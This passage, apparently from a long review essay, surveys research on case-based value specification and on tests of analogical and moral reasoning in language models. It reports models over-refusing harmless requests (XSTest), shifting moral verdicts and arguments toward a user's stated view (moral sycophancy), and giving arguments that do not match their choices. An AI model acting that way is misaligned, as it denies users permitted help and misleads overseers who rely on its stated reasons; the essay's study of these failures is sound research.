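Caputo argues that each approach to AI has the same problem as its legal counterpart. Principles are vague. Anthropic's researchers once trained a model on a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity. The model detected harmful content better than one trained on human ratings, but the researchers conceded that they had left it to interpret the principle. Cases are more concrete, but they don't determine how a model will extend them, and nobody can write enough to cover every situation.

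Caputo proposes using cases to specify what principles mean. Members of the public would choose principles, a language model would write borderline cases for each one, and people would judge these cases and explain their verdicts. If people who chose different principles agree about a case, that case becomes a fixed point for later decisions. Caputo would also add higher principles for resolving conflicts. For example, the majority's view might normally prevail but carry less weight when basic rights are at stake.

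In the household example, the employer's request would become a fixed point, but supporters of the consent rule and supporters of the power rule would disagree about the daughter's request for her father's message. The procedure would reveal this disagreement before a model had to act on either view, but only if a person or a system generated that case. Caputo's proposal is untested, and he calls for experiments.

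### Who picks the cases

Caputo objects that in Case Repositories the experts choose which features to vary. Lawyers may not think of what matters to a nineteen-year-old whose father pays her fees, and the public then rates only variations on the lawyers' list. Caputo would replace the experts with a language model that explores the possibilities more freely. But the model would then have some of the same influence, because if it rarely varies who pays for whom, it will seldom produce the cases that test the power rule. Asking people from many backgrounds which differences would change their minds would at least show what the lawyers or the model had missed.

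The order of decisions also matters because, under Horty's model, whoever decides an open case first constrains everyone who decides after them. If the order in which raters read the cases influenced that first verdict, as it did with Push and Switch, that influence would carry into later decisions. Courts can correct such a verdict by overruling it. A repository would need someone with the authority to overrule verdicts, and a way to find the later decisions that relied on them.

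### Which cases the search finds

Lawyers search for precedents using indexes that experts have built around legally relevant features. Chen and Zhang used embeddings because most other fields have no such index. Embeddings capture more than shared words, but they may still favour cases on the same topic. When the father's agent asks for help with next year's budget, the closest stored texts could well be about budgets, and the patients may not appear in the first 15 texts retrieved.

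Retrieving more cases helps only up to a point. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, accuracy was unpredictable with very few cases. It levelled off at about three cases in one group and five in another, but was still rising at ten in the Games community. Blass and Forbus's program had good precedents in memory but retrieved superficially similar cases instead. Searching by factors rather than by text might find the patients' cases, which share confidence, power and need with the father's request. But a model would first have to recognize these factors, and if it misses a breach of confidence in a budget request, it will search for the wrong thing.

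### When precedents disagree

When precedents disagree, MoralDM and Case Law Grounding both count which decision has more support. Suppose the father asks for the message about the pills, and a search returns 12 cases in which the model refused an employer and three in which it helped a doctor. If the model accepts all 15 as precedents, the count favours withholding the message by 12 to three. But that margin reflects how many conversations about employers someone happened to store, and storing another hundred would not strengthen the argument for withholding.

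Under Horty's model, one precedent constrains as much as a hundred identical ones. The 15 cases give the same ranking as the original two, with danger above confidence and confidence above need, and they still leave the father's request undecided. A procedure that ranks reasons can therefore detect when the precedents don't settle a case, whereas counting cases nearly always produces an answer.

Horty's original version assumes that the precedents are consistent, which is unlikely in a repository built from thousands of people's verdicts. Later versions drop this assumption. A developer could also learn from conflicts between precedents. Two raters who rank danger and power differently may disagree about values, or one may have considered a factor that isn't on the list, such as whether a father would help. Asking for their reasons would show which is the case, and until then the household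 model could refer requests like this one to a person.

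## Tests of analogical reasoning in language models

Researchers can now give language models the same kinds of tests that psychologists give people. If a household model can't match two cases by their relations when it is given both, it is unlikely to do so unprompted while drawing up a budget. Most of the debate has been about letter-string puzzles, the kind the program Copycat solved. These puzzles have nothing to do with values, but researchers can change all of a puzzle's surface features without changing its structure, which is hard to do with a story about a patient.

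### The dispute over letter strings

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave several kinds of analogy problem to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, without training it on any of them. According to the summary by Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024), GPT-3 matched or beat typical human performance on most of the problems, including letter strings, word pairs and grids of digits with a gap to fill. Its successor GPT-4 also did well at matching stories about very different situations. Nobody had designed either model for analogy, so the ability seemed to have come from learning to predict text.

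One concern was that the models had seen similar puzzles in training. Their training text contained the alphabet in its usual order many times, and probably many analogy problems with their answers. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested GPT-3 on letter-string puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and it did worse. *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) compared people and three GPT models on ordinary puzzles and on "counterfactual" ones, which require the same reasoning but are probably unlike anything in the training data. People did well on both kinds, but the models' scores fell sharply on the counterfactual puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the generality of human analogy-making.

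Here is a made-up puzzle of this kind. Suppose the alphabet begins

m q a t z k f w

and mqa changes to mqt. What does tzk change to?

In this alphabet *a* is the third letter and *t* is the fourth, so the last letter has moved one place along. The last letter of tzk is *k*, the sixth letter, and the seventh is *f*, so the answer is tzf. Someone who mistakenly uses the ordinary alphabet will answer tzl. Someone who takes the rule to be "the last letter becomes a *t*" will answer tzt, which is defensible but not what most people prefer. In a harder version the letters are two places apart, so maz changes to maf and qtk to qtw.

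To solve the puzzle, a model has to see the relation and also find a letter's place in an unfamiliar list. Finding the place is a kind of counting, which language models at the time did badly, so a model could grasp the rule and still give the wrong letter. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that this explained the failures. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters of the scrambled alphabet were, with gaps of no more than two places, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

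The researchers tested their explanation by giving the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. It solved them about as often as people did, although nobody told it to use a program for this purpose. Ordinary GPT-4 solved 21.7%, and the version with programs solved 22.5% when told not to run any, so the improvement came from running code. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning also helped, but much less. The model's errors resembled people's, with 38% following a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in an earlier study.

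A critic could reply that the program did the hard part by turning the letters into numbers. "mqa changes to mqt" became "1 2 3 changes to 1 2 4", and models are trained on plenty of puzzles like that. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve strange problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 produced this translation without help. This fairly answers the charge that the model only copied its training data, but it is less helpful for judging what a model can do with an unfamiliar letter order when it has no such tool.

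### Eight-year-olds and four models

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave simpler puzzles to adults, children aged seven to nine, and four models that are now old. Each puzzle came in three alphabets: Latin, Greek, and an invented list of keyboard symbols that began * @ % !. The rules were the same in all three. The table shows the share of answers that matched the answer most people prefer.

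| Who answered | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did worse than most of the models with ordinary letters, but they did no worse with symbols than with letters. All four models got worse with each step away from the Latin alphabet.

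The researchers also asked the models which symbol came one or two places before or after a given one, which helps check the counting explanation. Llama did poorly at this with the symbol alphabet, so counting may well explain its failures there. But Claude 3.5 answered these questions about equally well in all three alphabets, and its analogies still got worse. GPT-4o could answer them for the Greek alphabet but still lost 22 points on the Greek puzzles. For these two models, knowing the order wasn't enough. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that the models didn't apply the idea of an alphabet, an ordered list in which items have neighbours, to a list they had never used as one.

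Models also made different kinds of mistakes than people did. Between 5% and 21% of the models' answers followed the literal rule, the equivalent of tzt above, whereas adults and children never used it. Models had no trouble with rules about repeating a symbol, which don't require an alphabet.

The researchers limited each of the models' answers to ten tokens, the short chunks of text that models produce. This put the models at a disadvantage, because they had room for an answer but not for any working, while the children could think for as long as they liked.

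### The same puzzles in late 2026

Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of these models 1,200 puzzles each, using the scrambled alphabet from Webb and colleagues' 2025 study. The six kinds of puzzle involved moving a letter forwards, moving a letter back, extending a sequence, deleting a repeated letter, sorting letters into order, and replacing the one letter that broke a sequence.

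| Model | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart | Weakest kind of puzzle, two places apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.17% | 97.33% | extending (93%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% | replacing (48%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% | sorting (30%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% | replacing (3%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% | replacing (7%) |

People in the 2025 study solved 51.5% of the puzzles with letters two places apart. GPT-5.4 scored far higher, and only GLM-5.3 scored lower. Language models in general no longer fail when the alphabet is scrambled.

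Replacing the wrong letter remains difficult for several of them. With the made-up alphabet above, the model would have to turn mqzt into mqat. The wrong letter isn't always in the same position, so the model first has to find it, which may be why this is harder than moving the last letter along. But Long and colleagues point out that scores alone can't establish the cause.

The results also don't settle the argument about 2023. Long and colleagues don't report whether any of the models ran code, so better counting and better analogies could both have contributed. They used a single scrambled alphabet, which might have been in newer models' training data. GPT-5.4 also did worse with less reasoning effort, solving 89.33% of the easier puzzles at its lowest setting, ten percentage points fewer than at its highest. A household model that answers hundreds of routine requests might well run at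 a low setting.

"Human level" is a loose standard. Musker and colleagues note that on comparable letter-string problems, people scored between 20% and 80% in Webb's 2023 study and between 50% and 100% in Lewis and Mitchell's. The same model could therefore seem superhuman or weak, depending on which group it is compared with.

### Puzzles that depend on meaning

In a letter string, nobody has to decide which features of a letter matter. Moral cases are different, because a request for a message has a sender, a topic, a purpose and a history, and only some of these bear on whether to grant it. Musker and colleagues designed puzzles that require this kind of selection. In one of them, words stand beside rows of symbols:

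| Word | Symbols |
|---|---|
| horse | * * * * |
| ant | ! ! ! ! ! ! |
| chicken | ! ! |
| dog | * * * * |
| human | ? |

The answer is two asterisks. The number of symbols is the number of legs, and mammals get asterisks while other animals get exclamation marks. A solver has to find the two features that explain the pattern and ignore a horse's other features, such as its size and diet.

The researchers tested 194 university students, mostly undergraduates, and several models, of which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-405B did well enough to compare with the students. Claude 3 did about as well as the students on all four versions of this puzzle. GPT-4 did better than the students when the symbols depended on two features that weren't numbers, giving the expected answer about 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the students. When a feature was a number, such as the number of legs, GPT-4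 fell to between 20% and 30%. It also got the number of symbols wrong in a simple check that involved no analogy, which supports Webb and colleagues' point about counting.

Other puzzles paired words that were related to each other. If "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, then "oval" should go with c c. Here the three models did about as well as people. The researchers then changed the puzzles in ways that shouldn't matter much:

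- Changing the order of the rows made no difference to people but lowered the scores of all three models.
- Adding an irrelevant row, such as "pillow" with its own symbols, hurt people and models about equally.
- Replacing the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", cost people about 15 points. It cost Claude 3 about 50 and GPT-4 about 60.

The last result is the strangest, because GPT-4 and Claude 3 could usually complete the pattern of symbols when there were no words. People noticed that the words were useless and ignored them, but the models mostly didn't. Counting can't explain this result or the effect of the order of the rows.

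Musker and colleagues argue that critics tend to apply a double standard. When psychologists test people, they ask whether a failure had some cause other than a lack of ability, and whether a success only shows that the test was too easy. With language models, people often explain away successes but accept failures without question. Both kinds of result need the same scrutiny. By that standard, Claude 3 could draw these analogies, but probably not in the way people do.

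Requests to a household model contain many irrelevant details. The father's agent may mention the daughter's age, the date and the price of textbooks, in any order. If the order of the facts or an irrelevant price changes the model's answer, its answer to one tidy version of the request is a poor predictor of its answers to other versions.

### Stories that look alike

Tests with stories come closer still to moral cases, since stories involve people who want things from each other. In 2024 Zhivar Sourati and colleagues published a benchmark called ARN (Analogical Reasoning on Narratives). A model reads a short story and then picks which of two others conveys the same message. The researchers varied whether each candidate also resembled the first story on the surface. When the right candidate didn't, GPT-4 did worse than chance without solved examples to follow. Examples and step-by-step reasoning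 helped, but the best model still scored only about halfway between chance and human performance.

People have a similar bias when they recall stories, but when they had both stories in front of them, as in the study with Karla the hawk, they judged the match mostly by plot. GPT-4 also had all the stories in front of it and still chose the one with superficial similarities. So in models of that generation, the bias affected mapping itself. The models in the ARN study are old, and the improvement on letter strings suggests that current ones would do better, though letter strings have no story characters or settings that could mislead a model.

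### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can pass a test of analogical reasoning without finding the relation that the test's designers had in mind. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for this in ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. People saw the grids as pictures, while the models usually received them as rows of numbers, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour.

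OpenAI's o3, the best-scoring model, produced the right grid 77% of the time, compared with 73% for people. The researchers also asked the models and the people to state the rule they used, and judged each rule by hand. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was instead to find the numbers that occurred least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. The numbers were only arbitrary labels for the colours, but this rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer.

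About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a rule that was unintended, like this one, or wrong. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain, because the researchers couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules people gave with their correct answers. People might also have taken more shortcuts if they had seen numbers instead of pictures.

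Scores can also understate what a model understands. When the models received pictures, they often understood the change but failed to draw it. Even with software tools, o3's score fell to 29%, but it stated the intended rule 40% of the time. Gemini produced the right grid for 6% of the puzzles and stated the intended rule for 24%.

A model's stated rule doesn't prove how it reached its answer. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the model's grid was at least consistent with its rule, but the model could have found the grid some other way and then described it. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same puzzles, its rule fell into the same category in all three runs only a little more than half the time.

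Another way to expose a wrong rule is to test it more often. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles of this type, each with ten test grids. They evaluated models that anyone can download. The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Some of the failures may have been slips in applying the right rule. Even so, a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model has found a rule that works in general.

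A small network trained from scratch on three examples of each puzzle solved 18% of the test grids, and it solved all ten grids in only 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each puzzle, the same design solved 77% of the test grids, and all ten in 58% of the puzzles. Three examples apparently fit many partial rules, most of which the other 21 ruled out. This is encouraging for developers who add training conversations to rule out candidate values, but the extra examples came from the same puzzles as the tests, so the network only had to generalize to near cases.

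The patient conversations have the same weakness as a test with one grid. If a tester asks the household model whether to send a patient's prescriptions to the employer and the model refuses, the medical rule, the consent rule or the power rule could each explain the refusal. The tester could ask the model for its reason, as Beger and colleagues did, or follow Mondorf and colleagues and try ten versions of the request that vary who asks, what they want to know and whether the patient has agreed. The second method doesn't depend on the model describing its own reasoning accurately.

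### What happens inside a model

Researchers can also look for the relation in a model's internal activity. A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer the representation of a word can take in information from earlier words. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied how three small models complete analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". The researchers kept only analogies for which the model could name both authors and couldn't produce the answer from "*1984*" alone, so a failure had to come from the analogical reasoning.

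The researchers first blocked the flow of information from individual words to the end of the sentence. Blocking "*Persuasion*" had little effect, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" mattered, mainly in the middle and upper layers. They then used the model itself to translate the activity at these words into plain language. The translations contained facts about Austen whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. They usually contained the relation "author of" when the answer was right, but much less often when it was wrong.

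Lee and colleagues next tried to repair the failures. They replaced the first pair of words with a pair that had led to a right answer elsewhere, which fixed between 32% and 38% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, they copied the activity at the second word ("Jane Austen") into the word "as", which links the two halves. This fixed 26% to 38% of those cases, though that is a best case because the researchers reported whichever combination of layers worked best. So a model sometimes fails to extract the relation, and sometimes extracts it but fails to apply it to the new case. People mostly have trouble extracting the relation, according to earlier work that Lee and colleagues cite.

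They used stories to study mapping. Each problem had a source story, a true match and a look-alike that shared many of its nouns. For each word in the source, they found the word in the other story with the most similar internal activity, and then checked whether the choice was mutual. Their score for a pair of stories is

*M* = (number of mutual best matches) ÷ (number of words in the shorter story),

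where a "word" is strictly a token. In one pair, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs", although nothing on the surface connects them. This resembles the one-to-one pairing in Gentner's theory. When a model chose the right story, the source had a higher score with the true match than with the look-alike, especially in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the look-alike had the higher score in most layers. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the pairing causes the choice.

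Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, tracked how analogical reasoning develops in tiny transformers, the same general type of network as language models. They invented two sets of objects with identical relations inside each set, so every object had a counterpart in the other set. They trained the networks on these relations and most of the pairs of counterparts, then tested them on the remaining pairs. The networks first memorized the training data, then learned to combine facts, and only later solved the analogies.

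Inside the network, two things happened. The representations of counterparts, which are lists of numbers, moved closer together until the two sets had similar shapes. The network then got from one set to the other by adding the same list of numbers, *f*, each time:

target ≈ source + *f*.

If a language model stored the confidentiality cases like this, the same shift would take the patient to the daughter, the clinic to the aunt and the employer to the father. Nobody has looked for such a shift, but Minegishi and colleagues found similar signs in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 when they put a small invented puzzle in the prompt. The models' representations of counterparts became more similar in the later layers, where the right answer also became more likely.

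In 1973 the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that people complete "king is to queen as man is to…" by taking the step from king to queen and repeating it from man, so that the four words form a parallelogram. People's own answers fit this poorly. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked whether this was because the theory was wrong or because people's answers were poor. They collected answers from six models and had 390 people rate them alongside human answers. Raters slightly preferred the answers from five of the models to the human ones, and those models' answers also fit the parallelogram better. The advantage disappeared when the comparison included only the most common answers, so it came mainly from people's occasional poor ones. The researchers measured the fit in a separate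 map of word meanings, so their result describes the models' answers but not how the models produce them.

The training of the tiny networks was surprisingly fragile. They never learned to draw analogies when there were too few kinds of relation, or when the researchers held back 90% of the pairs. Larger networks were reliably better at combining facts but not at drawing analogies, and adding layers made the analogies worse. Networks this small are a poor guide to much larger ones, but the results suggest that a network can get better at combining facts without getting better at analogy.

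Mondorf and colleagues' grid puzzles hint at which similarities a larger model encodes. They compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity across puzzles and measured how often two puzzles that shared a property produced more similar activity than two that didn't, where chance is 50%. In the early layers, puzzles with similar layouts produced similar activity. In deeper layers, the best predictor was the action a puzzle required, such as recolouring or moving an object, at 73%, compared with 65% for a shared concept such as "inside and outside". Matching the puzzles for visual features barely changed the result for actions in those layers. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the model uses this grouping to find its answers.

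If something similar happens with values, a model might store the patient conversations mainly as cases of declining, and only secondarily as cases about confidence or power. A new case would then resemble them if declining already seemed right, so the resemblance wouldn't help the model decide whether declining is right. This is speculative, because recolouring a square is very different from keeping a secret. But the kind of similarity a model stores matters, because Liu, Bhatia and colleagues found that internal similarity between two values partly predicts whether training on one shifts the other.

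### The source case and the answer key

All these tests supply the source case. The changed letter string is in the question, the example grids are next to the test grid, and the matching story is one of two options. The tests therefore measure mapping, not retrieval. Their format also makes it clear that there is a pattern to find, whereas a question about next year's budget contains no hint that it should be compared with anything.

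The tests also have an answer key, which reflects what most people prefer or what the designers intended. Stevenson and colleagues marked the literal answer wrong, though they granted that it could be considered correct. Musker and colleagues avoid the word "accuracy" for this reason and report how often an answer matches their reference. The choice of key matters little for letter and grid problems. But if a test included requests like the daughter's for one of her father's messages, its designers would have to choose between the consent rule and the power rule to write the key.

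## Whether models pick out what matters morally

Some answers are mistakes under both the consent rule and the power rule. For example, the price of textbooks should not affect how the household model answers the father's agent. If the daughter asks for her own message, the model should send it, even though it refused her father. A verdict should change when something morally relevant changes and otherwise stay the same. Researchers can often test this without agreeing on the right answer to each case, as long as they agree on which differences matter.

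### Value against style

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested which features models extract from someone's choices. They showed nine models 5, 20 or 40 choices that an imaginary user had made between two AI assistants. The user always picked the assistant that combined a particular value with a particular style. The models then had to predict whether the user would pick an assistant with only the usual value or one with only the usual style.

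The benchmark covers 11 values, such as not harming others, honesty and respect for tradition. The styles are 20 contrasts, such as formal or informal address. One item is about assistants for legal work, and its descriptions run roughly as follows:

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Example choices | Avoids harming anyone involved and sends regular updates (the user picks this one) | Corrects past mistakes and sends updates only when needed |
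| Final choice | Avoids harming the legal team or its cases and interrupts only when necessary | Finds and resolves communication errors and sends frequent, detailed feedback |

In the final choice, a model predicts the first assistant if it follows the value and the second if it follows the style. Random guessing would follow the value half the time. The nine models followed it in only 30% of about 105,000 predictions, from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family in three of five comparisons. Respect for tradition was the only value that models followed about half the time.

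Ashkinaze and colleagues then changed the prompt on a smaller sample. Asking for a 50-word rationale before the answer lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because the rationales often focused on style. Telling models to put the user's underlying values ahead of shallow preferences raised it only to 33%.

### What the low score means

The example choices fit both patterns equally well. Someone who has picked frequent updates 40 times in a row may just like frequent updates, so predicting the second assistant is consistent with the evidence. This also explains why more examples didn't help, with a rate of 31% for the fewest examples and 30% for 40. When every choice ties the value to the style, 40 choices separate the two no better than five do. Extra examples did help in the grid puzzles, because they ruled out partial rules.

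The benchmark therefore measures which side a model favors when the evidence is evenly balanced. This is useful to know because the patient conversations leave the evidence evenly balanced.

The instruction to follow underlying values is harder to explain away, since it specifies which kind of feature should take priority. But it doesn't name the value, and the style can be mistaken for one. One of the example choices in the legal item includes praise for the "transparency" of regular updates. The difference in value is also less obvious than the difference in style, because resolving communication errors sounds a lot like avoiding harm, while frequent feedback is plainly different from rare interruptions.

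People only checked the materials and never took the main test, so there is no human score to compare with the 30%. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which value a user held, people predicted the matching choice 91% of the time and models 95%. Models can evidently recognize a value once someone names it. They have trouble inferring a user's value from a series of choices, and people might find that hard too.

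The benchmark differs from the household case in two other ways. The models predicted what someone else would choose, which doesn't require acting on any value of their own. They also learned the pattern from a prompt, and Lampinen and colleagues found that models generalize differently from prompts than from fine-tuning. All nine models are now old, and none reasoned at length before answering. The result is consistent with the prediction that models first extend a lesson to cases that look like the old ones, but it is weak evidence about trained values.

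### Requests that only sound harmful

Models also confuse wording with substance when they refuse requests. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a computer program. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a test that combines harmless questions like this one with contrasting questions that are unsafe. Meta's Llama 2 refused many of the harmless ones.

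Such a test needs both unsafe and harmless questions, because a model could score perfectly on the unsafe ones by refusing everything, or on the harmless ones by refusing nothing. The household model needs a similar check, in which patients ask for their own diagnosis. Their request shares nearly all its words with the employer's, but the model should grant it.

### When something relevant changes

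Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied whether verdicts respond to details that are known to affect people's judgment. They used 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. To each dilemma they added up to three details, one at a time:

- the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life
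- a vivid description of the suffering it would relieve, such as terrified screams
- a personal tie, such as the hostages being your family

They put every version to 22 models 60 times, varying the format of the question and the order of the options, and calculated

shift = P(break the rule, with the detail) − P(break the rule, without it).

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, most by 5 to 15 percentage points. Initially strict models shifted about as much as lenient ones.

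A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts similar in size to the models' but in a different order. The personal tie moved people most (12.2 points), followed by the suffering (10.5) and the benefit (8.3). For the average model, the benefit had the largest effect and the personal tie the smallest.

How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to how closely its shifts matched theirs. GPT-4o mini matched people's verdicts on 65% of the originals, while a small open model called OpenHermes matched only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts tracked people's somewhat more closely than GPT-4o mini's did for two of the three details. With 20 dilemmas this comparison is noisy, but it suggests that checking a model on familiar cases may not show whether it will follow people when the facts change.

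The experiment has no control for irrelevant details. Every addition also favoured breaking the rule, so any text that leans that way might have produced some of the shift. People also disagree about whether a personal tie should count, since a parent may put family first when a judge may not.

In one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, Sauter and Schirmer could adjust the sensitivity directly. They recorded the model's internal activity with and without a detail and averaged the differences into a list of numbers, *s*. While the model answered new dilemmas, they added a multiple of this list to its activity:

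new activity = old activity + α*s*.

The detail counted for more when α was positive and for less when it was negative. Scores on tests of other abilities fell by one to three points. A developer could in principle use this method to make a model give less weight to who is asking, but someone would still have to decide how much weight is appropriate.

### When nothing relevant changes

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, included the control that Sauter and Schirmer lacked. They took 200 dilemmas, each with one reason for an action and one against it, and turned them into 48,000 scripted conversations with four recent models. One of the four, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also rated every final verdict from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample, its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86%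 of the time.

| Change to the conversation | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| The user brings up the weather | None to speak of |
| The user adds a relevant fact | Moved by up to 0.66 in everyday dilemmas |
| The user states a view at the start | GPT-5.4 Pro and two Gemini models moved 0.04 to 0.13 towards it on average; Claude Opus 4.6 didn't move significantly |
| The two reasons swap places | Changed sides in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model |
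| The reasons come in two messages instead of one | Changed sides in 10% to 24% of cases |

All four models generally took into account new facts that ought to matter. For example, a user who wonders whether to expose a resort's unethical practices adds that there is no WiFi and only two hours until departure. In dilemmas about AI agents, though, Claude barely changed its response when the new fact favoured acting, but still responded to facts against acting. This may be sensible caution or rigidity.

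The weather is easy to ignore because it has nothing to do with the dilemma. The father's budget is a distraction that is harder to ignore, because it is the reason for his request.

The user's view had a small effect on average, but in individual cases the effect reached 1.5 points on the two-point scale. The models' arguments changed along with their verdicts. A judge model found more language justifying the user's preference once the user had stated one, a pattern that Tennant and colleagues call moral deliberative sycophancy. This would make oversight harder, because someone reading the household model's reasons for sending the message might find them good without knowing that the model would have produced the opposite argument for a different user. A user's opinion can still be relevant, since in a personal dilemma it can reveal what the user has promised or cares about.

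The effect of order also has a partly innocent explanation. On average, order made a significant difference only when the reasons came in separate messages, and then the later reason counted for more. In an ordinary conversation, someone who brings up a second consideration is often answering the first, and Tennant and colleagues suggest that order may hint at what a user wants to hear. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because the researchers ran each conversation only once, at settings that reduce randomness but don't remove it. People's verdicts also depended on order in the trolley experiments.

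### Whether the values have a stable order

When values conflict, the household model has to weigh them against each other. Its priorities should be transitive, meaning that if danger matters more than confidence, and confidence more than need, then danger should matter more than need. Without transitivity, no ranking of the values could have produced the model's choices.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, and violations of liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each question described two wrongs, in one sentence each, and asked which was worse. A set of 21 questions compared every kind with every other. The researchers made six sets, ranging from severe wrongs to mild ones, using descriptions from an earlier study. They presented each set in two orders,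 which gave 12 sets per model and 60 in all.

They read off the probability the model assigned to each option instead of collecting repeated answers. Let P(*x*, *y*) be the probability assigned to the answer that *x* is worse than *y*.

| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking fits every answer, with P at least 0.5 each time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking fits every answer, with P at least 0.9 each time | 8 of 60 |
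| The answers could come from switching between several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The last requirement allows a model to have more than one consistent outlook, but it implies that for any three wrongs

P(*x*, *y*) + P(*y*, *z*) − P(*x*, *z*) ≤ 1.

A model that is certain *x* is worse than *y* and *y* is worse than *z* must also be certain that *x* is worse than *z*. If it is undecided about *x* and *z*, it fails this requirement, though it can still meet the first one.

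The models met the first requirement in 36 of 60 sets, which is far better than chance. There are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to answer 21 questions, and only 7! = 5,040 of them form a ranking, so coin flips would produce a ranking in about one set in 416. The models' choices therefore have some structure, although a habit of favouring the first or second option could produce part of it.

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or how the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second mildest. Differences in ranking between the severe and mild sets are easier to defend, because a grave betrayal can be worse than a slight injury.

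Averaging each model's 12 sets hid all this. In Wasson and colleagues' averages, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the mildest, much like most people's. For several of them, this ranking matched none of the individual sets. Suppose a model calls physical harm worse than disloyalty with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.2 in the other. Its preference reverses with the order, but the average of 0.55 looks like a mild preference.

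The researchers ran all five models without extended reasoning, which might have made their answers more consistent. GPT-5.2 was by far the most consistent, with a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. People in earlier studies had also rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than the examples of disloyalty in every set, so the ranking may partly reflect severity.

### The same kind of argument every time

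Some researchers suspect that models respond to moral dilemmas in a stock style. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem, a theft of food and a broken promise, and collected over 600 responses. Judge models then sorted the responses into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

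Kasat and colleagues put 86% of the models' responses in the top two stages of moral reasoning, where only about 20% of people's reasoning falls. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. They conclude that the models produce "logically indistinguishable responses" to different problems and have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the substance.

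That goes well beyond the evidence. A response about the duty to keep promises and one about the right to life can both belong to stage five, so responses with the same label can make different arguments. The paper also describes its measure of consistency in two ways. Under the description in its appendix, a high score would mean that the models differ from one another in the same way on every dilemma. Each model could still treat the dilemmas differently.

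Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage arguments for choices that fit a lower stage. When a model's argument doesn't match its choice, reading the argument won't reveal what the choice depended on.

### What models know when asked

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think that research of this kind has become too pessimistic. Their main target is MoReBench, the benchmark from which Tennant and colleagues took their dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Strong models usually score between 60% and 75% against these lists.

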